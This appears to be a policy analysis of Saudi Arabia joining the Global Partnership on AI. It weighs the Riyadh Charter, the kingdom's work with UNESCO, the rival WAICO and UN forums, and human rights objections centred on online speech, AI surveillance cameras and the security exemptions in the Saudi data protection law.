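The charter overlaps a good deal with the OECD's Principles. ICESCO names the OECD Recommendation among the texts that inspired the charter, and both documents call for fairness, human control, accountability and some way for people to challenge or repair harm. The charter seems to go further on compensation, since the OECD's principles call only for people to be able to contest a result.

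ICESCO wrote the charter in response to existing international principles, which it argues claim to be universal but ignore local cultures, are too general, and fail to separate public from commercial uses of AI. It wants a "local universal", meaning principles that begin from the values of the Islamic world but make sense to everyone. The charter therefore draws on Islamic ethics and gives the family a central role. It concentrates on ICESCO's fields of education, science and culture, while the OECD's text covers the whole economy.

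ICESCO presents "truth and authenticity" as the charter's main innovation. Under this principle, AI should not only be transparent but also contribute to knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. The idea is attractive when AI produces so much convincing text, but it raises the question of who decides what is true. The OECD's text includes respect for freedom of expression alongside action against disinformation, while ICESCO's account of the truth principle has no such safeguard.

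ICESCO's outline of the principles also omits democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, all of which the OECD's second principle names. Human dignity and fairness cover some of the same ground, and the full text may include wording that the outline omits, but the emphasis is clearly different. This matters for GPAI because Al-Ghamdi gave reinforcing the charter as one purpose of joining. The texts are similar enough for a government to support both, but the charter gives Saudi Arabia a basis for arguing that the more political parts of the OECD's standard should be adapted to local values.

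### The work with UNESCO

UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, has given the Saudi programme more outside recognition than any other body. The relationship mainly involves a research centre, an assessment and a conference.

The centre, ICAIRE, focuses on policy advice and training in AI ethics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026, giving it a legal framework. Its link to UNESCO does not make it independent of the government. According to ICESCO, its director in 2024, Abdulrahman Habib, was also SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer. The centre may do useful research, but it is poorly placed to judge SDAIA's work.

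The assessment used UNESCO's method for helping member states measure how ready they are to adopt AI ethically. Al-Ghamdi highlighted UNESCO's report on Saudi Arabia in the same December 2024 speech as the OECD ranking, and Arab News reported that UNESCO had praised the country's progress. The report is better evidence than the ranking because UNESCO examined the country instead of counting its submissions. But it assessed readiness, and a country with the right institutions and strategies can still use a particular system badly.

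The conference was UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which SDAIA organised in Riyadh in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), it had 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, thanked the kingdom for hosting it and stressed the importance of the partnership. She also urged participants to make more use of women's talents in AI.

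At the opening, Al-Ghamdi restated the Saudi record, saying that more than a million people had learned the basics of AI through the national training scheme and that the kingdom had accredited over 12,000 specialists and experts. If the national strategy counts specialists in the same way, that figure is more than half of its 2030 target. He also listed AI ethics tags, which reward organisations for following the principles, among the launches of 2026. He had already described such tags as launched in December 2024, so this may have been a new version.

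In his comments on international rules, he said that countries should share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures (reported in English in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026)). This position is close to the thinking behind the Riyadh Charter and is probably the best available guide to what Saudi Arabia will argue for in GPAI.

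### Is it image-building?

Critics could understandably dismiss all this as public relations. The kingdom has collected a ranking, a charter, a UNESCO centre, a global forum and now a seat in GPAI, and it has publicised each of them. The treatment of the OECD ranking strongly supports this view, because a count of submissions was presented as a judgement on regulation.

The government's best reply to the suggestion that it joined only for a good headline from New Delhi begins with its work on AI ethics, which started five years earlier. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, said in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026) that the kingdom began work on its AI ethics principles in 2021, the year UNESCO adopted its own, and published them in 2022. The first version came out that August, a few months before the release of ChatGPT drew wider interest to AI policy.

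The government can also point out that it began with voluntary principles, added guidelines and a method for managing risk, and has now drafted a policy with duties for its own ministries as well as for companies. ICESCO singled out the Saudi principles and three other countries' texts for including arrangements to apply them, which many ethics charters lack, though ICESCO is a partner of SDAIA.

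Most governments join international bodies partly for prestige, but a government seeking prestige can also be committed to the rules. If Saudi Arabia wants foreign companies to trust its rules, it has a commercial reason to follow them, because companies that find the rules unreliable can invest elsewhere.

This reply is enough to refute the claim that the Saudi programme is only image-building, since SDAIA has built institutions, trained a great many people and produced guidance that organisations can use. It is less convincing on whether the rules restrain the state. The commercial incentive works best for what investors care about, such as clear procedures and data security. It does much less for a citizen who wants to challenge a government body's use of AI, because that citizen has no investment to withdraw. Adopting the Responsible AI Policy and then publishing an audit of a ministry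 under it would be much stronger evidence of restraint than another ranking or forum.

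## The case for admitting more countries

In the New Delhi statement, GPAI's co-chairs said that expansion "on the basis of shared values" brings more national and regional perspectives into a common approach to AI. Money can't have been much of a motive for existing members to welcome Saudi Arabia, since it and Malta together add EUR 40,000 a year in dues.

The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* makes a more general argument. AI is a general-purpose technology that affects every country, while each new international AI initiative involves a different set of countries. The OECD concludes that the response has to be inclusive and presents GPAI as a suitable place for it.

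### What the members want to work on

The co-chairs listed the main projects that ministers want GPAI to pursue:

- tracking more public policies in the OECD's online database, and adding live data on computing capacity and investment in AI
- making it easier for organisations to report on how they follow the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that came out of the G7, and persuading more of them to do so
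- analysing new developments, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence)
- adding open-source tools to a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, and contributing to the India summit's Trusted AI Commons
- developing an AI Policy Toolkit to help economies worldwide benefit from AI
- examining how AI is changing agriculture and other priority sectors.

Most of this is practical work that a government can help with whatever its political system. The policy database gains from wider participation because governments supply many of its entries.

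The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the OECD, NATO and the World Trade Organization. It recommends working together in specific domains rather than first seeking full agreement on broad principles. That supports bringing Saudi Arabia into GPAI's projects, but it is somewhat at odds with GPAI's rules, which require countries to commit to broad principles before joining.

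GPAI plans to write the AI Policy Toolkit with organisations, regions and countries outside its membership. This is good evidence that the members want to work beyond their own group, but it also shows that they can do so without admitting new members.

### The argument for a wider GPAI

Governments are more likely to apply guidance they helped to write. Most of GPAI's members still come from the OECD, and a text from a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies is easy to dismiss as foreign. ICESCO made a similar complaint about existing AI principles when it drew up the Riyadh Charter. If Saudi officials and experts work on GPAI's reports, they can present the results at home and to their neighbours as partly their own. They may also notice where a recommendation assumes laws or institutions that many countries lack.

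Membership also exposes a government to questions from other members and observers. At Plenary meetings, they can ask how a Saudi ministry applies the principles the kingdom has accepted, and they can cite the rule that new members must "sustain" the conditions of entry. The kingdom would not have to face that audience outside GPAI.

Another argument is strategic. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China. Other governments want access and expertise, and if GPAI turns them away, they can look for partners elsewhere.

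The first of these arguments is sound for GPAI's practical guidance but weaker for the OECD AI Principles. Members from outside the OECD have no vote on the Principles, and the G20 and Egypt had taken them up without GPAI having to expand.

The argument that members can question a country once it joins depends on their willingness to ask. GPAI's rules set aside no session for examining a member, and a government that kept quiet about Saudi Arabia's application for diplomatic reasons may well keep quiet now. Private questions can still be useful, since officials may answer them more frankly, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone has asked.

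### What widening costs

GPAI decides almost everything by consensus, so each new member gets a veto. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a technical standards body, says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that consensus has become "much more difficult to reach" in a fragmented world, though he was not talking about GPAI.

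A rough calculation illustrates how much two extra vetoes matter. Suppose each of 44 members has a 1% chance of objecting to a given text, independently of the others. The text then passes about 64% of the time. Adding two similar members lowers this to 63%. But if one of the newcomers has a 20% chance of objecting, perhaps because the text deals with surveillance or freedom of expression, the figure drops to 51%.

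These numbers are invented, and real governments bargain over wording before they block anything. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of members matters less than how far a newcomer's views differ from everyone else's. Saudi Arabia probably adds very little difficulty on agriculture or computing data, but it could add a lot on the state's own use of AI. That effect would be hard to see, because drafters who expect an objection tend to soften the text in advance.

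Admitting more countries can also weaken the values that define the group. The co-chairs want both diverse perspectives and shared values. These are compatible when newcomers disagree about priorities, such as whether to study farming or finance first, but they conflict when a newcomer disagrees about whether the principle on human rights and democratic values limits what its own government may do.

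Admissions also set precedents. After accepting one government, members will find it awkward to refuse another with a similar record, and the government they accepted will have a vote. The damage done by the Saudi precedent depends on how seriously members applied the human rights condition to Saudi Arabia.

Better data and more usable guidance are fairly strong reasons to widen GPAI. The case is much weaker if the aim is to change how a new member governs, because GPAI has few ways to follow up after a country joins.

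### WAICO, the Chinese-led alternative

Governments that want a different forum now have the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to sign the agreement establishing it. Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, but according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), no country had formally announced membership before the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

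Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list of 37 comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. SESEC counts Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
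|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
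| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Saudi Arabia is not on the list, dated 7 August 2026, and there seems to be no public report that it has signed since. The Arab signatories are Algeria, Oman and Sudan, so WAICO has three Arab members to GPAI's one.

WAICO's first stated priority is to build AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It also intends to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) similarly emphasises joint research and reducing inequalities. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out, but in August the members had not yet settled the organisation's leadership and governance.

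SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. The two differ most in their terms of entry. GPAI asks applicants to commit to human rights and democratic values, while WAICO says it is open to any state and stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A government uncomfortable with GPAI's second principle can join WAICO without accepting it.

It is too early to say how much WAICO will do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a meeting of policy specialists on 23 July, where speakers called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also thought, wrongly, that it had few African participants. African countries made up ten of the first 29 signatories and are now 13 of the 37. The criticism about commitments is more persuasive, because the members still had much to decide.

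SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China makes up a large part of that population. Most of the members have limited technological capabilities, according to SESEC, so they may depend heavily on Chinese technology and, in time, on Chinese standards.

Oman's reasons for signing show why a Gulf state might find WAICO attractive. Ameerudheen (2026) reported in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* that Ali Amer Al Shidhani, the Omani official who signed, expected membership to strengthen the country's AI capabilities and give it access to the latest technology and research. He also hoped that Oman would contribute to international rules on AI, which is close to the Saudi case for joining GPAI. But GPAI doesn't supply its members with technology, so China's offer is more tangible on that point,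 if WAICO delivers it.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN held the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue has no membership, so all 193 UN member states can take part without applying. Companies, academics and civil society groups also attended the first meeting. Oweke explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and parallel negotiations that also produced a scientific panel on AI.

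| | GPAI | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 46 countries and the European Union | 37 signatories by 7 August 2026 | Open to all 193 UN member states |
| Condition on values | Adherence to the OECD's AI standard | None beyond the purposes of the UN Charter | None beyond UN membership |
| Main purpose | Policy guidance, data and tools | Building capacity and sharing technology | Discussion among all governments |
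| Saudi Arabia | Member since February 2026 | Had not signed by 7 August 2026 | Took part in July 2026 |

The Dialogue's main advantage is its breadth. Several participants in the Brookings meeting saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, due in May 2027, so it cannot replace a standing body with a budget and a work programme.

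In consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group put safety first. This helps explain the appeal of WAICO, which promises capacity. Among GPAI's projects, the AI Policy Toolkit comes closest to meeting the same demand, but it offers policy advice, which cannot replace chips or trained engineers.

The United States and China also disagree about the UN's role. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was the only country to push back when countries discussed AI at the UN. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported a global framework and aligned itself with developing countries.

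Saudi Arabia's reported activity in Geneva was modest. During the Dialogue, Al-Ghamdi met UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, to review their cooperation on AI and discuss partnerships for developing ethical policies (Arab News, *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation*, 2026). The meeting continued an existing relationship and gives little idea of what Riyadh wants from the Dialogue itself. Two months later, Riyadh hosted UNESCO's forum on AI ethics. The kingdom's UNESCO-linked research centre presented this as confirming Riyadh's standing as a partner in AI governance (Hassan, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, 2026). The government evidently sees GPAI as one platform among several.

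### Are these rival blocs?

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO, so countries don't divide neatly into a Western camp around GPAI and a Chinese camp around WAICO. Saudi Arabia's accession to GPAI therefore doesn't show that it chose the West. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, at a summit in Washington in late June, and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Al Shidhani said that Oman presents its views at technology forums in both the East and the West.

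Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had all been in GPAI for at least two years when they signed up to WAICO, China's organisation, so admitting a country to GPAI does not keep it out of WAICO. This weakens at least the crudest strategic argument for widening GPAI. Admission may still give a country a second source of advice and a reason to keep its rules compatible with the OECD's.

However, the overlap is confined to GPAI's eight member countries from outside the OECD. Three of them have signed the WAICO agreement, while none of the 38 OECD countries has. The United States is not in WAICO, and China is not in GPAI. The idea of rival blocs therefore describes the situation among the OECD countries quite well, and participants in the Brookings meeting worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would push the whole debate further toward rival blocs.

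Saudi Arabia is in the group of eight, where belonging to both GPAI and WAICO is common. Its absence from WAICO is weak evidence that it chose to stay out, because Argentina, India, Malta and Singapore have also not signed. The kingdom could still join WAICO or ask its council for permission to attend as an observer, and GPAI's published conditions forbid neither.

WAICO and GPAI could become rivals over standards. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body to which six of the founding members belong, WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together. GPAI does not set technical standards, but its definitions, reporting formats and catalogue of tools influence how governments and companies judge AI systems. Agentic AI may be an early test, because GPAI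 is already analysing it and participants in the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for it. If WAICO and the OECD gave conflicting advice on such systems, a government that belonged to both would have to decide which to follow when writing its own rules or buying software.

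## The human rights objection

GPAI asks new members to show that they play a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia imprisons people for what they write online, and its data protection law gives public bodies wide exemptions for security. A critic can conclude that GPAI's members either admitted a country that didn't meet the condition or read the condition so loosely that it requires very little.

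No organisation appears to have made this argument publicly about the Saudi accession, so it is an inference from wider criticism of the kingdom. Rights groups do follow Saudi AI partnerships. ECDHR's *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's AI Partnership* raised concerns about a July 2025 agreement between Saudi and Kuwaiti AI governance associations. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) cited the Saudi AI company HUMAIN as an example of investment that sidesteps human rights.

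Campaigners have objected to a Saudi role in digital policy before. They called it hypocrisy when the kingdom hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, according to Computer Weekly. Their silence about GPAI may only mean that few of them pay attention to it.

### The record on online speech

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, gives Saudi Arabia 25 out of 100 for internet freedom in its latest survey, the same score as a year earlier. The survey, described in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), rates 38 countries on 21 questions and covers June 2025 to May 2026.

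Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* gives Saudi Arabia 13 points out of 25 for access to the internet, 7 out of 35 for limits on content and 5 out of 40 for violations of users' rights. More than half of its points come from access. On the individual questions, none of which is about AI, the kingdom received full marks for infrastructure and zero for state surveillance, the punishment of online activity and the legal protection of free expression.

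Other organisations document individual cases:

- Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, is serving 20 years for satirical posts on X, according to ALQST's *Abdulrahman al-Sadhan*. ALQST, a Saudi rights group, says that he spent most of his first two years in custody in enforced disappearance.
- Turki al-Jasser, an online journalist, wrote about subjects such as Palestine and women's rights. A court convicted him of terrorism and treason, and the state executed him in June 2025.
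- Ahmed al-Doush, a British bank analyst, received ten years in May 2025 over his use of social media. Courts later cut the sentence to eight years and then to five. Amnesty International's *Release Arbitrarily Detained British National* (2026) calls his trial unfair, and the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention has concluded that he should go free immediately.
- Anojan Sivarasa, a Sri Lankan migrant worker aged 24, faces execution for a Facebook comment that Human Rights Watch says a Saudi court deemed blasphemous. Police arrested him on 1 July 2026, more than four months after the kingdom joined GPAI. Amnesty International called for his release in October.

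MENA Rights Group, which works on legal cases in the Middle East and North Africa, says that Saudi Arabia and several neighbouring states deliberately use counter-terrorism law against online expression. This helps explain why a journalist's writing could lead to a terrorism conviction.

Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* says that Saudi authorities released dozens of people serving long sentences in 2025 but continued to imprison many others for their opinions or beliefs. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* also reports the releases, along with continuing severe restrictions.

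Pressure on critics continued after the accession. In May 2026 the Saudi media regulator questioned 49 citizens over 68 alleged violations on social media, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026). People had been complaining that a state-owned company favoured foreigners for senior jobs. From 30 April, Meta also blocked access within the kingdom to the Facebook accounts of ALQST and several other critics, at the Saudi government's request.

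Some of this repression relies on technology but not on AI. Freedom House describes a Saudi campaign against critics abroad that has included extensive use of spyware. Shortly before Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, attackers reportedly infected the phones of his friends and relatives with Pegasus, Israeli spyware that gives access to a chosen person's phone.

### What critics say about Saudi AI

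The evidence about AI systems is more limited. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* reports that the municipality of Riyadh has put more than 1,600 AI-powered cameras in parks and squares. Their stated purpose is to encourage responsible conduct and detect "unsafe or irregular behavior," and the state alone decides what counts as irregular.

SDAIA's non-binding AI ethics principles generally prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. But the Arab Center points out that the Gulf states' frameworks exempt security applications from their rules on responsible use. It reports that critics call this "ethics-washing", meaning using ethical language to avoid real accountability.

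The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) raised a different concern in 2026, after HUMAIN announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer. The companies want to build "sovereign AI", which would let Saudi organisations keep their data, models and computing infrastructure under their own control. HRF asked whether the same capabilities could strengthen surveillance and censorship. The worry is reasonable, because a government that controls the whole system doesn't depend on a foreign supplier that can refuse to support abusive uses.

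Neither the Arab Center nor HRF cites a case in which a Saudi AI system helped the authorities identify or convict a critic. HRF does cite a case from Kazakhstan, where police stopped a political blogger after facial recognition labelled him a "civil activist". The published evidence on Saudi AI therefore mostly concerns what the systems could do.

The general record still matters to that assessment, because a camera network that flags unusual behaviour is more dangerous in a country where a court can sentence someone to 20 years in prison for satire. But the record on speech cannot by itself show that the Saudi state has misused AI.

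### The data protection law

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law is the main binding text that could limit such misuse. A royal decree enacted it in September 2021, and the government has amended it since. The current *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024) gives people five rights over their data:

1. to know the legal basis and purpose of collection
2. to see the data that an organisation holds about them
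3. to obtain it in a readable form
4. to have it corrected, completed or updated
5. to have it destroyed once it is no longer needed.

The law covers public bodies as well as companies. It treats biometric data and information about political or religious belief as sensitive, and it requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. People can withdraw their consent at any time, complain to the regulator and sue for compensation. Organisations that break it can face fines of up to five million riyals (about $1.3 million).

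SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, compared the law's original 2021 text with the European Union's data protection regulation and found many features in common. It called the law an important step forward, but had doubts, mainly about enforcement and vague exceptions for security and the kingdom's reputation. SMEX also believed the government had passed the law to attract international business.

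The exceptions weaken most of the protections that a person would need against the state:

| General rule | Exception |
|---|---|
| An organisation needs consent to process personal data | A public body needs no consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements |
| People may see the data held about them | A public body may restrict access for security. Any organisation must refuse access that would harm the kingdom's security, reputation, interests or foreign relations |
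| An organisation collects data from the person concerned and uses it only for the original purpose | A public body may use other sources and purposes for security or the public interest |
| Whoever collects data must identify themselves | This does not apply when they collect it for security |
| An organisation may not pass on data without consent | It may give the data to a public body that needs it for security or the public interest |

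The law does not define "security purposes". A company that relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent may not process sensitive data, but the security exemption for public bodies has no such limit. A ministry could therefore process a person's facial images or evidence of their political views without that person's consent.

Security exemptions are common elsewhere. SMEX notes that European law also allows governments to restrict access to personal data for security reasons. However, European countries must have data protection authorities that are independent of the government, while Saudi Arabia has given this role to SDAIA, which answers to the prime minister.

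### SDAIA as regulator and developer

SDAIA and its National Data Management Office jointly act as the data protection authority, according to CMS. SMEX had expected the office to take over from SDAIA after two years. That would have changed little, because the office is a branch of SDAIA.

SDAIA also runs some of the state's most important data systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Economy Policy and SDAIA's Role* lists the National Information Center among the bodies SDAIA oversees. The centre belonged to the Interior Ministry until July 2017, when King Salman transferred it to the new State Security Presidency (MENA Rights Group, 2022).

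SDAIA develops surveillance tools as well. Its vice president, Sami bin Abdullah Moquim, described several in *SDAIA*, an Asharq Al-Awsat article about preparations for the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Baseer, which SDAIA built with the Interior Ministry, measures crowd density in and around the Grand Mosque. Another joint system, Sawaher, analyses live feeds from security cameras across the holy sites. SDAIA also supports the biometric registration of pilgrims.

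Millions of people make the pilgrimage, and these tools can help prevent a deadly crush by warning of overcrowding early. The objection is that nobody independent of SDAIA and the ministries has the job of checking whether the authorities use similar tools for other purposes.

Suppose a resident of Riyadh thinks that a camera in a park has flagged her behaviour, and wants to know what the municipality recorded. Under the law, her complaint could go like this:

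1. She asks the municipality for her data. It can refuse by saying that security requires the restriction.
2. She complains to SDAIA. If it takes up the case, a committee appointed by SDAIA's president examines whether there was a violation.
3. The president or a delegate must approve the committee's decision before it takes effect.
4. The law gives a right of appeal to anyone penalised by the committee. It does not give an equivalent right to a complainant who is unhappy with the result.
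5. She can ask a court for compensation, but she has to show that a violation of the law harmed her. That will be hard to do without seeing the data.

If SDAIA built the camera system, the same organisation would also judge her complaint. The English text of the law is also unclear about whether the fines apply to public bodies. A separate article requires each public body to discipline employees who break the law.

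None of this proves that SDAIA has handled a complaint unfairly. But if the Saudi government wants to show that its AI is grounded in human rights, it could start by giving SDAIA's regulatory role to another body.

### What the condition asks for

Defenders of the accession can argue that GPAI's condition concerns a country's role in AI policy, not its general human rights record. The wording partly supports this, since it refers to "responsible AI" and does not mention courts, prisons or the death penalty. On this view, Sivarasa's death sentence is grave but has no bearing on GPAI membership.

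This argument works against the broadest form of the objection, because GPAI's members could have explicitly called for a test of a country's whole human rights record if they had wanted one.

It works less well for the state's own use of AI. The mission statement in GPAI's 2022 terms used almost the same phrase, "the responsible adoption of AI grounded in human rights". The founders' statement of 2020 applied the idea to the development and use of AI. In both texts, human rights are a standard for how people build and use AI, as well as for what governments write about it. The condition also covers a country's domestic role, so the natural reading includes the cameras in Riyadh, the exemptions in the data law and SDAIA's double role.

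Even on that reading, the evidence doesn't settle whether Saudi Arabia met the condition. A country can take a proactive role in responsible AI while falling short in some of its own practices, and the condition sets no minimum. Members could reasonably have given weight to SDAIA's guidelines and its work with UNESCO, or have asked for an independent data regulator first.

The condition leaves so much open that it can exclude a country only if a member chooses to apply it strictly. This makes the second half of the objection, that the condition demands little, easier to defend than the claim that Saudi Arabia failed it.

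### Whether anyone can check or enforce it

GPAI does not publish applications or assessments. Saudi Arabia's application may contain strong evidence on human rights, and publishing it would be the simplest way to answer the objection.

GPAI used to tell applicants slightly more about what it would examine. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) said that the assessment drew on the applicant's letter of intent and "selected reference metrics", and linked to a separate document about the metrics. The current conditions don't mention metrics.

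The OECD says that countries wanting to take part in its work on public governance must show "through an assessment/review" that they are willing and able to follow the relevant standards. GPAI's published procedure does not require a comparable review, although GPAI works within the OECD and could adopt the method.

Enforcement after admission is even weaker, because the rules approved in 2024 left out the old procedure for expelling a member. The rules do allow members to propose a review of GPAI's working methods and to change them by consensus. A member could therefore propose a suspension procedure, but any member, including Saudi Arabia, could block it.

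Civil society representatives could have raised the matter in the Steering Group or the Plenary, but it is not public whether any of them spoke about Saudi Arabia.

### Other members with poor records

Türkiye is the closest comparison among existing members. Vesteinsson writes that the Turkish authorities routinely arrest and imprison people for what they say online, particularly for criticising President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In April 2026 the Turkish parliament passed a bill that would tie social media accounts to a government identity system and effectively end anonymity on those platforms. The bill had not received final approval by the end of May.

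HRF also reports that Türkiye has used facial recognition to identify protesters. This is more direct evidence of AI being used for repression than HRF or the Arab Center offers about Saudi Arabia.

Türkiye did not have to meet the second condition because it was already a member when the merged partnership began. GPAI's concept note did not address how any of those first members used AI domestically.

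India, one of GPAI's founders, has drawn milder criticism. Since February 2026, it has required social media platforms to remove content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, down from 36 hours. The rules came with a sensible requirement to label AI-generated material, but civil society groups fear that officials will use them against journalism and satire. Vesteinsson also criticises the United States, where federal agents carried out extensive surveillance of online activists in Minnesota.

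These cases show that GPAI's members do not treat a troubling record as a bar to taking part. A critic who objects only to Saudi Arabia needs to explain how it differs. One difference is severity. Freedom House gives the United States 73 points out of 100 and Saudi Arabia 25. Another is whether people can challenge the state. American courts have suspended most of the state laws requiring age checks on social media, while Freedom House gave Saudi Arabia no points on a question that covers judicial independence.

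Türkiye's membership makes it harder to argue that GPAI's members were unusually lenient toward Saudi Arabia, but it also strengthens the suspicion that GPAI's human rights language has little effect on which countries belong.

### How the Saudi government and its supporters can reply

The Saudi government does not seem to have answered this objection directly. Its general position, according to a Saudi Press Agency announcement carried by Arab News, is that the kingdom supports responsible, "human-centric" AI and is expanding its regulatory framework. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia is protecting users' privacy and data from harmful AI* cites the ethics principles and the data protection law, and describes the kingdom as the regional leader in AI regulation. SDAIA presents its camera systems as a public safety measure.

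Much of this is a fair answer to complaints about companies. The kingdom's first comprehensive data law gives customers and employees rights they can use against a business. But its exemptions apply where the state's own interests are strongest, so it is a poor answer to complaints about the state.

Supporters of the accession can also argue that engagement works better than exclusion, since keeping Saudi Arabia out of GPAI would not have freed any prisoners. The Arab Center, though sharply critical, makes a version of this argument. It sees the Gulf states' ethical frameworks as an opening, because a government that publishes principles on surveillance has accepted that surveillance needs a justification, and campaigners can then hold it to those principles.

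The UN's 2024 forum in Riyadh is a less encouraging precedent. Freedom House reports that after a Saudi activist criticised the kingdom's human rights record there, the Saudi authorities pressed the organisers to take down the video and transcript. The video later reappeared on YouTube without much of the criticism.

Members also had an option between full membership and exclusion. GPAI's rules allow non-member countries to attend the Plenary as observers, and ministers can invite them to discuss particular subjects. Members could have worked with Saudi experts on that basis while asking for an independent data regulator, or for an outside review of Riyadh's cameras, before giving the kingdom a vote.

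## The view that membership changes little

A sceptic can share GPAI's aims and still doubt that joining it changes much, because GPAI makes no binding rules, conducts no inspections and mostly publishes material that governments can ignore. Saudi Arabia got a seat, a veto and some good publicity in return for modest dues and a loosely worded promise. If membership involves nothing more, the accession matters less than either the Saudi announcement or the human rights objection implies.

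### How GPAI nearly lost its secretariat

GPAI's early history supports this view. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a new one that year but failed. GPAI recorded the failure in its concept note for the merger but did not explain it.

The members then extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May and proposed two options:

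1. keep GPAI's existing governance, but with a secretariat outside the OECD
2. create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name.

GPAI's Executive Council chose the second option on 7 March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. This settled GPAI's future two days before its hosting arrangement ran out.

The concept note gives several reasons for joining the OECD but does not compare the two options. A merger would reduce costs and duplication, and GPAI could use the OECD's established ways of running meetings and managing experts. Joining would also remove the funding problem that members had failed to solve in 2023, because OECD rules would govern the financing and members would not need to negotiate a separate memorandum. An independent secretariat would presumably have needed a new host, staff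 and budget within four months.

Some members seem to have worried that the OECD would absorb GPAI. They made keeping GPAI's identity a priority, and one member asked for clarifications on equal standing and control of the budget, and the final text includes them.

### What went wrong before the merger

No formal independent evaluation of GPAI's effect on national policy appears to be public. The closest substitute is a Brookings commentary, *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), which attributes GPAI's difficulties to its structure, funding and mission.

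Canada and France wanted an independent institution that they would lead. They set up the centres in Montréal and Paris to oversee the working groups, so the two countries organised all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of that work, and neither they nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute.

The same structure made GPAI hard to fund, since governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI's founders had also suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI lists the annual contribution before the merger as EUR 54,000. If all 29 members had paid it, the secretariat would have received about EUR 1.6 million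 a year. The comparison is rough, because Canada and France paid for their centres separately.

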